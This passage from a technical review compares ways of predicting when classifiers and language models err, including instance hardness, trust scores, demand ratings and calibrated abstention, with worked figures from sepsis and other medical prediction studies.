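The error predictor was trained on about 3,650 marked answers in each round, as well as 2,000 cases from the knowledge base. The baseline was not trained on any such data for nine of the ten classifiers. The exception was the support vector machine, whose probabilities went through Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns a classifier's output into a probability. Houston and Cosma did not test an ensemble, the trust score, or recalibrated probabilities for the other nine classifiers.

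The error rates suggest that recalibration would have mattered. A calibrated model that always predicts the more likely class can't be wrong more often than a model that predicts every patient survives, which is wrong for 19.5% of these patients. Six of the nine classifiers without Platt scaling were wrong for 22 to 27%, so their probabilities can't have been calibrated. One likely reason is that Houston and Cosma chose each model's settings to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on deaths and the accuracy on survivors. A model can score higher on this measure by predicting death more often than the true probabilities justify.

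When a model predicts death too readily, the predicted label alone is a strong indicator of error. If the logistic regression was right for 75% of the patients who died and 75% of those who survived, which would produce its 25% error rate, it would miss 222 of the 889 deaths and wrongly predict death for about 918 of the 3,670 survivors. "Dies" predictions would then make up four-fifths of its errors but only one-fifth of its correct answers. A score that flagged every "dies" prediction and nothing else would have an error AUROC of about 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the hardness score and 0.72 for the raw probability.

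Houston and Cosma don't report how the errors divide between the two predictions, so the true figure for the label alone may be lower. But the later XGBoost model from the start of this report, which classified 77.7% of patients correctly, had a similar imbalance, and its published figures imply an error AUROC of about 0.84 for the label alone.

Part of the hardness score's advantage may come from the same clue. In a cohort where one patient in five dies, most patients have neighbors who nearly all survived. Neighborhoods become more mixed as the risk of death rises, so k-diverse neighbors will tend to flag the patients the model predicts will die. Recalibrating the probability of death would also use this clue, since it can move "dies" predictions up the error ranking relative to "survives" predictions. A score that mainly flags predictions of death would be of little help to the doctor,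 because those are the predictions she most needs to see.

The support vector machine is the only classifier with recalibrated probabilities and the only one on which the hardness score did clearly worse than the predicted probabilities. That fits the argument, but one case is weak support. The support vector machine's probabilities reached 0.71, about the same as those of the other classifiers, and the gap arose mainly because the hardness score fell to 0.61.

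### Leaving out cases that "should be misclassified"

Houston and Cosma repeated the comparison without the patients whose records point to the wrong outcome, such as a patient who died although nearly everyone similar survived. They argue that no method could identify such errors without knowing the outcome. Removing these patients cut the error rate from about 18% to 12% for XGBoost and from 21% to 10% for naive Bayes.

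Both scores then ranked errors better, but the probabilities improved more. Averaged over the ten classifiers, error AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.79 for the hardness score and from 0.71 to 0.78 for the probabilities, so the hardness score's average advantage shrank from 0.034 to 0.009. It still had the higher AUROC on eight classifiers, tied on quadratic discriminant analysis and lost on the support vector machine. By precision-recall area, it won on only four and tied on one, although the paper's text reports six wins.

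A hospital couldn't apply this filter to new patients, because the filter requires their true outcomes, so the results for all patients are the ones that matter in practice. The filter also isn't neutral between the two methods, because it uses disjunct size, which is one of the inputs to the hardness score. Still, the second analysis suggests that much of the advantage came from patients with misleading records, for whom the classifiers' probabilities were worst.

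### What abstention would achieve

On the same patients, Houston and Cosma tested abstention by moving the cut-off in steps from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimated risk. Stricter cut-offs reduced the share of errors but left fewer patients with a forecast, which they warn won't suit every use. They describe this test only for the hardness score, not for the predicted probabilities.

A rough calculation illustrates what the difference in error AUROC means for a doctor. It assumes that the risk scores of right and wrong forecasts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the hospital withholds the riskiest fifth of the forecasts.

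| Classifier and score | Error rate with every forecast shown | Error rate with a fifth withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw probability | 25% | 19% |
| Logistic regression, hardness score | 25% | 17% |
| XGBoost, either score | 18% | 12.5% |

Under these assumptions, the hardness score lowers the logistic regression's error rate by about two percentage points. XGBoost does nearly as well without withholding any forecasts as the logistic regression does with the hardness score and a fifth of its forecasts withheld.

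### Forty-five data sets

König and colleagues covered a much wider range of problems, from plant classification to loan approval. They started with a benchmark of 72 data sets and removed 15 that contain images. They removed another 12 because the classifier made too few mistakes or predicted the same class for every test case. Some of the easiest problems are therefore missing from the results.

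Their baseline is stronger in one respect, because they trained an error predictor on the classifier's probability instead of using the probability directly. The predictor could learn from marked answers how the probability relates to mistakes. They then added the hardness measures. The table gives averages over the 45 data sets.

| Training of the error predictor | Inputs | F1 | Precision | Recall |
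|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same data set | Classifier's probability | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| On the same data set | k-disagreeing neighbors | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| On the same data set | Probability and all four measures | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| On the other 44 data sets | Classifier's probability | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| On the other 44 data sets | Four hardness measures | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
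| On the other 44 data sets | Probability and all four measures | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

The last row shows the best result. If we take the averages at face value, the predictor that used only the probability would find 28 of every 100 errors and raise about 10 false alarms. With the hardness measures added, it would find 49 and raise about 11.

The gain was smaller when the error predictor learned from the same data set, with F1 rising from 0.40 to 0.48. No single measure beat the probability significantly, although k-disagreeing neighbors reached the same F1 as the full combination. Class likelihood did worse than the probability, with an F1 of 0.34.

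Training on other data sets may have produced a larger gain for two reasons. Pooling provides many more marked mistakes, which helps a predictor with five inputs more than a predictor with one. It also makes the predicted probability less informative, because the same value means different things in different problems. With two classes, a probability of 0.5 means the classifier is undecided, but with ten classes, a class with that probability may be far ahead of the others. A cut-off learned on 44 data sets may therefore work badly on the 45th.

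F1 can't separate these explanations, because it depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking. In the pooled test, the predictor based on the probability had high precision and low recall, so it flagged few cases. A looser cut-off might have found more errors and raised its F1 without changing the ranking. König and colleagues don't report error AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

In the pooled test, an average of 84% of the unflagged answers were right with or without the hardness measures, so the measures showed no average benefit for someone who reads only those answers. Yet the combined predictor found more of the errors and flagged a smaller share of the correct answers. Within a single data set, those two improvements would increase the share of unflagged answers that are right. The average can stay level only because the gains differ between data sets, and König and colleagues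 note that their method worked poorly on some of them.

The classifiers in this study were random forests and gradient boosting, so the results seem to contradict the small gains for strong classifiers on sepsis. The k-disagreeing classifiers measure may help explain this, because it uses many other algorithms and so is a kind of ensemble. A developer with those extra classifiers could also average their probabilities, and König and colleagues did not test whether the hardness measures would improve on that average. They also chose the extra classifiers by their accuracy on the test cases, which may have helped the measure slightly.

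### The Risk Advisor's results

Lahoti and colleagues tested the Risk Advisor on four kinds of tabular data, with four classifiers for each. The tasks were to predict people's income from census records, whether law students would pass the bar exam, whether a wine would get a good rating, and whether a patient had heart disease. The wine classifiers were trained only on white wines and tested on whites and reds. The heart disease classifiers were trained on patients in Cleveland and tested on patients from the United States, Britain, Hungary and Switzerland.

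Each cell gives the error AUROC of the classifier's own confidence, then that of the Risk Advisor, with the classifier's error rate in brackets.

| Data | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.80, 0.80 (16%) | 0.80, 0.80 (16%) | 0.75, 0.87 (22%) | 0.83, 0.86 (22%) |
| Law school | 0.70, 0.83 (19%) | 0.76, 0.77 (15%) | 0.71, 0.86 (28%) | 0.75, 0.86 (31%) |
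| Wine quality | 0.62, 0.66 (31%) | 0.57, 0.75 (37%) | 0.65, 0.74 (35%) | 0.72, 0.75 (37%) |
| Heart disease | 0.70, 0.78 (28%) | 0.68, 0.72 (20%) | 0.75, 0.72 (19%) | 0.76, 0.79 (25%) |

The Risk Advisor usually did better, but its gains were mostly on classifiers that made more errors than another classifier on the same data. In each row, the classifier with the fewest errors gained at most 0.04, and the random forest for heart disease lost 0.03. The other classifiers gained between 0.03 and 0.18.

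On the law school data, the support vector machine has a 31% error rate and the neural network has 15%. Many of the support vector machine's mistakes are therefore avoidable, and a second model built from boosted trees can learn to predict which cases it gets wrong. It would be simpler to use the neural network instead, which would halve the errors and still give every student a forecast.

Lahoti and colleagues repeated the census test after removing women from the training data, and the law school test after removing Black students. Both groups remained in the test data. The Risk Advisor is meant to detect gaps like these, but its average gain grew only on the census data, from about 0.04 to 0.06. On the law school data, it stayed at about 0.10. Across all 24 combinations of data and classifier, including these, the Risk Advisor won 21, tied two and lost one on error AUROC. On precision-recall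 area, it won 22 and lost two.

The gains for random forests may be overstated because they were measured against a special uncertainty score from earlier research instead of the share of trees that voted for the predicted class. Lahoti and colleagues also left out recalibrated probabilities, arguing that recalibration doesn't change the ranking, but it can when there are two classes.

The study did include the trust score, which is closer to a hardness measure because it compares how far the new case is from each class. It beat the classifier's own confidence in 8 of the 24 combinations, tied in one and lost in 15. On the census data with logistic regression, it reached 0.65, compared with 0.80 for the confidence. The Risk Advisor works from the original features, so its success is evidence that a second model can find a weak classifier's errors, but not that measures of similarity or overlap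 can.

### Using hardness in training and probability for new patients

Valeriano and colleagues tested their two steps, filtering by hardness and rejection by calibrated probability, on benchmark data and on three data sets from routine work in the Brazilian health system. They also tried an alternative to each step. They filtered the training data with a measure based on how training cases influence a single algorithm, instead of instance hardness averaged over several algorithms. To decide which forecasts to withhold, they replaced calibrated probability with an uncertainty estimate from a collection of ensembles.

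This gives four combinations of filter and rejection rule. In most cases, the researchers preferred filtering by instance hardness and rejecting by calibrated probability, which gave the best balance between performance and the share of patients without a forecast. The result is evidence against assuming that a more elaborate uncertainty estimate must be better than a recalibrated probability. None of the four combinations uses a hardness score to decide which new forecasts to withhold, so the study didn't test whether doing so would work better.

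Filtering can also push predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Suppose 100 patients have similar records and 20 of them die. If the algorithms give each patient a 20% risk of death, the patients who died have a hardness of 0.8 and the survivors 0.2. A filter that removes everyone above 0.7 leaves only survivors, and a classifier trained on them will predict almost no risk for similar patients. Calibration can restore the 20% only if the developers fit it on data that still include the deaths.

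Valeriano and colleagues report that filtering raised accuracy on 85% of the data sets that Smith and colleagues tested, but object that overall accuracy can rise while performance on the smaller class gets worse.

A model trained with hard cases as a separate class may still fail to recognize them in advance. Houston and Cosma describe a 2021 study in which Abad and Lee identified patients with doubtful mortality labels and trained XGBoost to predict "challenging" as a third class. The model found only 14% of the challenging patients, and only 31% of the patients it labeled challenging belonged to that group. Its performance in identifying patients who died rose from 87% to 96%, but some of that rise may come from moving the difficult patients into another class.

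### The comparison still missing

In the sepsis study and the Risk Advisor tests, gains were large for weak or poorly calibrated classifiers and small for the strongest. Gollakota and colleagues similarly found that a second model had a negligible advantage over classifiers that were already well calibrated. The results of König and colleagues are the main evidence for a larger gain on strong classifiers, but they depend on F1 and on a set of extra classifiers. The evidence therefore best supports using a hardness score when a hospital has a weak model that it can't retrain or replace.

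None of these studies tests whether hardness still helps once the classifier's probabilities have been corrected using the same marked answers. On the sepsis patients, a fair test could work like this:

1. Train XGBoost and logistic regression, and keep their answers fixed throughout.
2. Use the held-out marked answers to recalibrate the probability of death, and compute the chance of error from the recalibrated probability and the predicted label.
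3. Train an error predictor on that chance of error together with the hardness measures, using the same marked answers.
4. Compare both scores with the trust score and with the averaged probabilities of several separately trained models.
5. Report the error rate at fixed levels of coverage, separately for "dies" and "survives" predictions.

The important figure is the gain from step 2 to step 3. If it is close to zero, the hardness measures may still help explain a doubtful forecast, but they don't help find errors. Since the error AUROC on this cohort has a standard error of about 0.01, a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 would be hard to confirm without patients from more hospitals.

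The test should also repeat training with different random seeds. Riley, Collins and colleagues found that one patient's estimated risk can change widely when developers rebuild a model on a different sample. An error predictor adds a second fitted model that can also vary, and Houston and Cosma's system draws its 2,000 knowledge-base cases at random. Two versions could have the same error AUROC and still flag different patients. A hospital that withholds the tenth of the 4,559 forecasts rated most likely to be wrong would withhold 456. If two versions agree on only half of these, each withholds 228 forecasts that the other would show, so whether a doctor sees one of those forecasts depends on the seed.

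## Tests on image classifiers and language models

On tabular data, the strongest classifiers gained little from a hardness score. Image classifiers and language models are far larger than those classifiers, and their inputs are pixels or text instead of a few clinical measurements. Both differences could make a hardness score less useful, because an accurate network leaves fewer errors to find and because it is harder to identify earlier cases similar to a new one among photographs than among patients.

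### The trust score on tables and photographs

Jiang and colleagues tested their trust score on both kinds of data. The score compares a case's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. They first trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each of five small public data sets. They then sorted the test cases by trust score and measured the share of right answers among the highest-scoring cases and the share of wrong answers among the lowest-scoring. The trust score consistently beat the classifier's own confidence.

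It also beat a ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes, which doesn't use the classifier's prediction. This supports including the prediction in a hardness measure. The ratio can show that a case lies clearly within one class, but not that the classifier chose a different one.

Jiang and colleagues did not compare the trust score with recalibrated confidence, which might have achieved part of the gain on any two-class table.

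Researchers trained a neural network on a small set of handwritten digits and repeated the comparison at successive stages of training. The trust score performed better throughout, but its advantage shrank as the network became more accurate.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the trust score on four larger image collections. Their networks were right on 99% of handwritten digits, 95% of house numbers, 94% of photographs in 10 classes and 70% of photographs in 100 classes. The trust score gave little or no improvement over the network's confidence, and they call the result on the 100 classes essentially negative. A shortage of errors to detect can't explain that result, because the network got 30% of those photographs wrong.

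### Why distances lose meaning

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. If every feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two cases is a sum with one term per feature, and the relative spread of such a sum shrinks as terms are added. With eleven features, as in the sepsis model, the distances between random pairs of cases typically vary by about 18% around their average. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with that many features the distances vary by only about 1%. The nearest cases of two classes are then almost equally far from the case being scored, so the trust score is close to 1 for every case.

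The theory behind the trust score has the same difficulty. The score's first step is to locate the region where most cases of a class lie, and Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in that step. With D features and n cases, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(2D)), so halving it takes 4^D times as many cases. That is 64 times as many for three features and about a trillion times as many for twenty.

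Real photographs are less extreme, because neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors and the images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Jiang and colleagues show that if the data lie on or near a surface with fewer dimensions, the bound depends on the surface's dimension.

The number of features is only part of the explanation. In the image tests, Jiang and colleagues measured distances in the networks' last layers, not between raw pixels. They tried the final outputs, the layer before them, and a version of that layer compressed to 20 numbers, and found little difference. As *A Canary in the Neural Mine* suggests, distances in these layers may mostly repeat information already in the probabilities.

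Distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar an image is, rather than whether it is misclassified. *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* points out that most misclassified images probably lie close to correctly classified ones, so there may be no distance cut-off that separates the two. Networks can also place unfamiliar images in the same region of feature space as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. A distance score would then miss the unfamiliar images too.

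Combining the neighbors with the classifier's output can limit the damage. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) does this with a method called NeighborAgg. In an example with logistic regression on credit-card defaults, the method generally lowered the confidence of wrong answers. It lowered confidence most where similar cases were densely packed, where many close neighbors can contradict a wrong prediction. But this example uses a simple classifier on tabular data, where hardness scores already did well.

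### The top-class probability as the standard to beat

Researchers developed new methods for finding an image classifier's errors faster than they compared those methods fairly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), by Jaeger and colleagues, describes four research fields that each used their own measures and baselines. In their large comparison, the classifier's probability for its top class was hard to beat across image data sets.

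They also criticize tests in which the only failures come from images of unknown classes. A skin-cancer classifier may receive an image of a disease it wasn't trained on, but it may also receive an image of a known disease taken with a different camera. The change of camera can cause errors even though the correct label stays the same, and a score that only detects new diseases would miss those errors.

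The networks in this comparison are outdated. Current image classifiers are much more accurate than the one that got 70% of the 100-class photographs right. But if the trust score's lead over the plain probability shrinks as accuracy rises, the plain probability will be harder to beat on better networks.

The 2025 soft-label method is a successor to ConfidNet, the small network that estimates the probability a classifier gave to the true class. Its training targets distinguish confident right answers, doubtful right answers and wrong answers. On images of house numbers and ten-class photographs, training on these targets helped the predictor find more errors with fewer false alarms. Adding artificially altered images to the training improved the balance between errors found and false alarms. The method did significantly better than most of the four rival error predictors it was compared with.

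Versions that used only the network's final layer typically did better than versions that also used its inner layers. The soft-label paper cites earlier work in which the inner layers helped when some training labels were wrong. Wrong labels are very common in medical image collections, so the result on cleanly labelled photographs may not hold for medical images.

### How much a confident error should count

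Whether one method beats another also depends on how a study summarizes the risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues object that the usual area under it gives too much weight to errors with a low risk score, and a short calculation shows how much. Rank n test cases from the highest risk score to the lowest. An error at rank r adds this amount to the area:

(1/n) × [1/(n − r + 1) + … + 1/n]

With 1,000 images, an error in the middle of the ranking adds about 0.0007, and an error on the image ranked safest adds about 0.0075. A mislabeled test image that the network classified correctly and with high confidence can therefore count as much as eleven errors in the middle of the ranking.

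The corrected measure divides undetected errors by all cases, not just the answered ones, so each error adds r/n². The error on the safest image then counts twice as much as the one in the middle. For a large test set, the corrected area works out as

e × (1 − e) × (1 − A) + e²/2

where e is the classifier's error rate and A is its error AUROC. A lower value is better. A network with 5% errors and an error AUROC of 0.90 gets 0.006. Another with 10% errors and an error AUROC of 0.93 gets 0.011, because its better ranking doesn't make up for the extra errors.

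Traub and colleagues found that none of the existing measures that combine many cut-offs met all the requirements they set. They also suggest using only part of the curve when some coverage levels are irrelevant. For example, a hospital that can review at most a fifth of its images needs only the part between 80% and 100% coverage.

### Closing the gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot's analysis implies that a new risk score can reduce only the ranking part of the gap to a perfect selective classifier. This helps explain why so many scores make little difference on images. Averaging five networks reduced the gap the most, but it takes five times as much training.

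Rabanser's thesis proposes an alternative that takes less computation. A developer saves copies of one network at several points during training and checks how much their predictions for a new image disagree. The final answer is less reliable if the answer kept changing from copy to copy. The method doesn't require changing the network's design or training objective, and Rabanser reports state-of-the-art results for it. Like averaging, it measures how unstable the prediction is rather than how far the image is from other images.

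The thesis also studies networks trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that outsiders can't work out whose records the developer used. Many risk scores got worse under this noise, but the one based on saved copies remained robust. A hospital that trains on confidential scans may need to choose its risk score again after adding privacy protection.

Rabanser shows that a developer can also manipulate risk scores by training a model to give low confidence for a chosen group while keeping its overall accuracy high. A lender could use this to turn away certain applicants and cite the model's uncertainty as the reason. His defense combines cryptographic proof of which model is running with a check of its calibration. If a model gives 60% confidence to a group of answers and 95% of them are right, the low confidence may be artificial. The check requires test cases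 from the affected group.

### Language models and hidden probabilities

A language model produces text by giving a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If it answers a question with options A to D, the probability of the letter it chooses can serve as its predicted probability. Many companies don't show these numbers to users. Later training that rewards preferred answers can also distort the probabilities, for example by pushing them toward 0 or 1. Reasoning models write out a long argument before they answer. The argument usually determines the letter, so the letter's probability gives little information about whether the argument was sound.

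Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what each question demands and learn from a model's graded answers which demands lead to failure, without using the model's probabilities. In the terms used for tabular data, the ratings are label-free hardness measures and the model trained on them is an error predictor. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

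There are 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences, including medicine; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
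| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Atypicality is high for unusual questions. A model may answer a common question correctly just because it saw something similar in training. Volume is higher for tasks that would take a competent person longer. Ten easy sums require no more skill than one, but a model that gets each sum right 98% of the time gets all ten right 82% of the time.

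A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options.

Human experts would take too long to rate thousands of questions, so Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o, giving it written descriptions and three example questions for every level. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks, including a set of medical calculations. On a sample, the researchers compared its ratings with levels that five people had agreed on after discussion. The average agreement was 0.86, though Zhou and colleagues call this figure an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another.

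The same scales can describe a model's abilities. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For the largest Llama model in the study, the ability in natural-science knowledge was 4.3. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the demand of 4 on the second scale exceeds its ability of 2.

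To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 language models. Each forest used a question's 18 ratings and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. This avoids the problem with distances between photographs, because it reduces a question to 19 numbers that each have a meaning.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions

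Zhou and colleagues compared the ratings with two other ways of predicting success. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which represent the words of the question as lists of numbers. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the full text of the questions. They tested all three on held-out questions from familiar tasks, and on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training.

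Each cell gives the error AUROC, followed in brackets by the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Further-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (1%) | 0.81 (3%) | 0.84 (4%) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (2%) | 0.74 (5%) | 0.79 (8%) |
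| New benchmarks | 0.75 (4%) | 0.48 (11%) | 0.69 (12%) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked errors no better than the further-trained Llama, but they were much better calibrated. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The ratings ranked errors better on new tasks, and their advantage grew on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did slightly worse than chance.

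GPT-4o was also the model whose errors were easiest to predict from its own ratings, with an AUROC of 0.88. The further-trained Llama, which didn't use the ratings, also did best on GPT-4o and reached the same AUROC, so this may be because GPT-4o's errors are more regular rather than because it rates its own weaknesses especially well.

The ratings worked less well on reasoning models than the averages suggest. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, their AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the ratings' AUROC exceeded that of the further-trained Llama by less than 0.01 for o1, compared with about 0.09 for GPT-4o.

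Suppose a user withholds the riskiest fifth of o1's answers. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the sepsis models, the error rate falls from 16% to about 7% if the AUROC is 0.85. With an AUROC of 0.71 and the same starting error rate, it falls only to about 11%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a lack of very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of the collection correctly, including many level-5 questions, so the ratings didn't extend to the difficulty at which it would usually fail. Newer models have since overtaken all 15 models, which makes the published abilities out of date and the shortage of hard questions worse. Today's leading models resemble o1 more than GPT-4o, so o1's weaker results are a better guide to them. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of scales for the hardest questions, running from 5 to 10 and above.

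Some of the AUROC on familiar tasks may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from an easy task and 100 from a hard one, and gets 95 and 40 right. A score based only on which task a question came from would have an error AUROC of 0.81, but it would be useless to someone who works on only one task, such as a doctor who asks only about drug interactions. Zhou and colleagues' simplest baseline is the model's overall average accuracy, which gives every question the same score and so has an AUROC of 0.5. On familiar tasks, each task's average accuracy would be a harder baseline to beat.

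The ratings can also help developers evaluate a model at lower cost. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Both rival predictors use the text of the question, not the answering model's confidence. Users who can't see a model's probabilities can still estimate its confidence by asking the model how confident it is, or by repeating the question and comparing the answers.

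Stating a confidence takes little extra compute, since the model only has to add a number to its answer. But the number is also generated text, and the model may not have calculated it from anything. Stated confidence also ranks answers poorly if the model uses only a few values, because many answers tie. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 20 wrong. It states 90% for 85 answers, of which 12 are wrong, and 70% for the other 15, of which 8 are wrong. The error AUROC is only 0.66. Withholding the 15 answers stated at 70% lowers the error rate from 20% to 14%, but a hospital that wants to withhold 30 can't use the stated confidences to choose the other 15.

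One of the demand scales rates how much a question requires knowing what one does and doesn't know. It doesn't measure whether a model's stated confidence is accurate, for example whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

Asking a model the same question several times gives a finer scale. If it chooses B in seven out of ten attempts, the agreement is 70%. For a model that answers without reasoning first, this estimates the hidden probability of B. The standard error is about 14 percentage points, so ten attempts can't reliably distinguish 70% from 80%. Any distortion in the hidden probability also affects the estimate. If later training has pushed B close to 100%, all ten answers will be B. A reasoning model produces a new argument on each attempt, so agreement can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the probability of the final letter. Ten attempts take about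 ten times as much computing as one.

Agreement can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned an outdated drug dose, it may give the same wrong dose in all ten attempts. Demand ratings might flag the question if the model usually fails on questions that require as much medical knowledge. But two questions with identical ratings get the same estimate even if the model has learned one answer and is guessing at the other, and agreement might separate those. The two signals could therefore work better together than alone. One could test this by adding stated confidence and agreement to the 19 inputs and measuring the gain within each task.

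### Checking an answer against the evidence

A separate model can also supply the confidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, apply this to scientific claims and to biomedical questions that can be answered from research abstracts. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim or question into simple conditions and marks at least one as critical.
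2. A second model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence. It estimates the probability that the sentence supports the condition and the probability that it contradicts it.
3. Fixed rules turn the results into an answer. A contradicted critical condition always leads to "no" or "refuted".
4. The confidence in a condition is the gap between its strongest support and its strongest contradiction. The system takes the largest gap among the critical conditions and abstains if it is too small.

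With six language models, abstaining on low-confidence answers substantially reduced the error rate at moderate coverage, while accuracy without abstention differed only modestly between the models. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that judging whether the evidence is sufficient matters more than choosing the best model. But the design makes similar accuracies likely, because the six models only split the inputs into conditions, and the same second model and rules then determine every answer. The study thus provides little evidence of how reliable the six models are when they answer by themselves.

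Taking the largest gap can also hide the condition that is in doubt. Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 65. The gap is 0.93 for the effect on blood pressure, which the abstract strongly supports, but 0.05 for age, which it barely mentions. For biomedical questions, one supported critical condition is enough for a "yes" if no other is contradicted. The system therefore answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.93, although it has almost no evidence about patients over 65. If it used the smallest gap, its confidence would be 0.05 and it could abstain.

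A gap near zero is also ambiguous, as is a total near zero in Houston and Cosma's evidence conflict. The studies may disagree, or the abstract may not address the condition.

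## Abstention and deferral in medicine: past records, screening programmes and trials

A risk score affects care only once someone sets a threshold and decides what happens to cases above it. Researchers can test abstention safely on past records, as Houston and Cosma did for patients at one hospital. Deferral is harder to test this way, because the result also depends on what a doctor would have decided about the deferred cases.

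### Sepsis at five hospitals

In *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms for Sepsis* (2025), Campagner, Agnello and colleagues built models that use age, sex and routine blood tests to detect whether a patient has sepsis now. The most informative test measures how much monocytes, a type of white blood cell, vary in size. They trained the models on 1,809 emergency patients in Palermo, 83 of whom had sepsis, and tested them on 3,535 other patients from emergency departments and intensive-care units in Palermo, Padua, Udine, Arezzo and Milan.

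The abstention rule uses only the model's probability of sepsis. The model predicts "sepsis" at 75% or more and "no sepsis" below 25%, and abstains in between. If the probabilities were correct, this would be Chow's rule with an abstention loss of 0.25. The table shows the results for the quarter of the Palermo patients whom the team had kept out of training.

| Model | Patients who get an answer | Share of "sepsis" answers that are right: all patients, answered patients | Share of sepsis cases found: all patients, answered patients |
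|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94% | 0.43, 0.51 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Support vector machine | 98% | 0.59, 0.62 | 0.86, 0.81 |
| Random forest | 92% | 0.57, 0.71 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| Decision tree | 92% | 0.32, 0.67 | 0.86, 0.85 |
| XGBoost | 97% | 0.60, 0.72 | 0.86, 0.90 |

The test group had about 452 patients, of whom about 21 had sepsis. Going by the published rates, XGBoost made about 15 errors (3 missed cases and 12 false alarms). Withholding about 14 answers left about 9 errors and lowered the error rate from 3.3% to 2.1%. This was an efficient use of abstention because nearly half of the withheld answers were wrong.

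Only 21 patients had sepsis, though, so each one counts for about five percentage points in the last column. Campagner and colleagues report a margin of error of 0.03 for these shares, which matches a calculation based on all 452 patients. Based on the 21 with sepsis, it would be about 0.15, so the changes in that column could easily be due to chance.

The support vector machine found a smaller share of sepsis cases after abstention. This can happen when a model's confidence is lower for the sepsis cases it classifies correctly than for those it misses, because abstention then removes correct answers and keeps the misses.

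Sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases found) can also look too high when it is calculated only on patients who received an answer. Campagner and colleagues derived a simple rule from the decision tree, using two blood values and an explicit "abstain" region. In the test group, it found 17 of the 21 sepsis patients, missed one and gave no answer for three. Its sensitivity is 94% if those three are excluded and 81% if they are included. The right figure depends on what happens to them. If a doctor examines them promptly, abstention has helped, but if the hospital treats "no answer" as reassurance, they are three more missed cases.

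All the models did worse on the other groups of patients, although the differences were not statistically significant. The chance that a model ranked a sepsis patient above one without sepsis was 0.91 to 0.98 in the Palermo test and 0.75 to 0.95 elsewhere. The models also abstained more often, but each still answered for more than half of the patients in every group. Only the random forest answered for 70% or fewer, in three of the groups. Abstention usually still reduced errors. An exception was Milan, where the laboratory didn't measure the most informative blood value and the team had to estimate it from the others. Only six of the 100 Milan patients had sepsis, so that result is very uncertain.

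More frequent abstention at a new hospital can be a sign that its patients differ from those in the training data. But a rule based on the model's own probability abstains more often only if the model becomes less confident. Sepsis was present in 4.6% of patients in Palermo's emergency department and 33.5% in Padua's intensive-care unit, so a probability that was correct in Palermo would probably be too low in Padua. Some patients in Padua would then get a confident "no sepsis" when the model should have abstained. Even if the probabilities were correct, a rule with these thresholds would answer "no sepsis" for a patient with a 24% chance of having it, which few doctors would accept.

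Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) designed another sepsis model, COMPOSER, to check for unfamiliar patients separately. It uses conformal prediction to compare a patient's record with earlier ones and gives no answer if the record is too unlike them. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied its use in two emergency departments in San Diego, where deaths among sepsis patients fell by about 17% compared with the period before. This before-and-after comparison can't establish how much of the fall was due to the model, or whether abstention contributed to it.

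### Psychosis and the price of high accuracy

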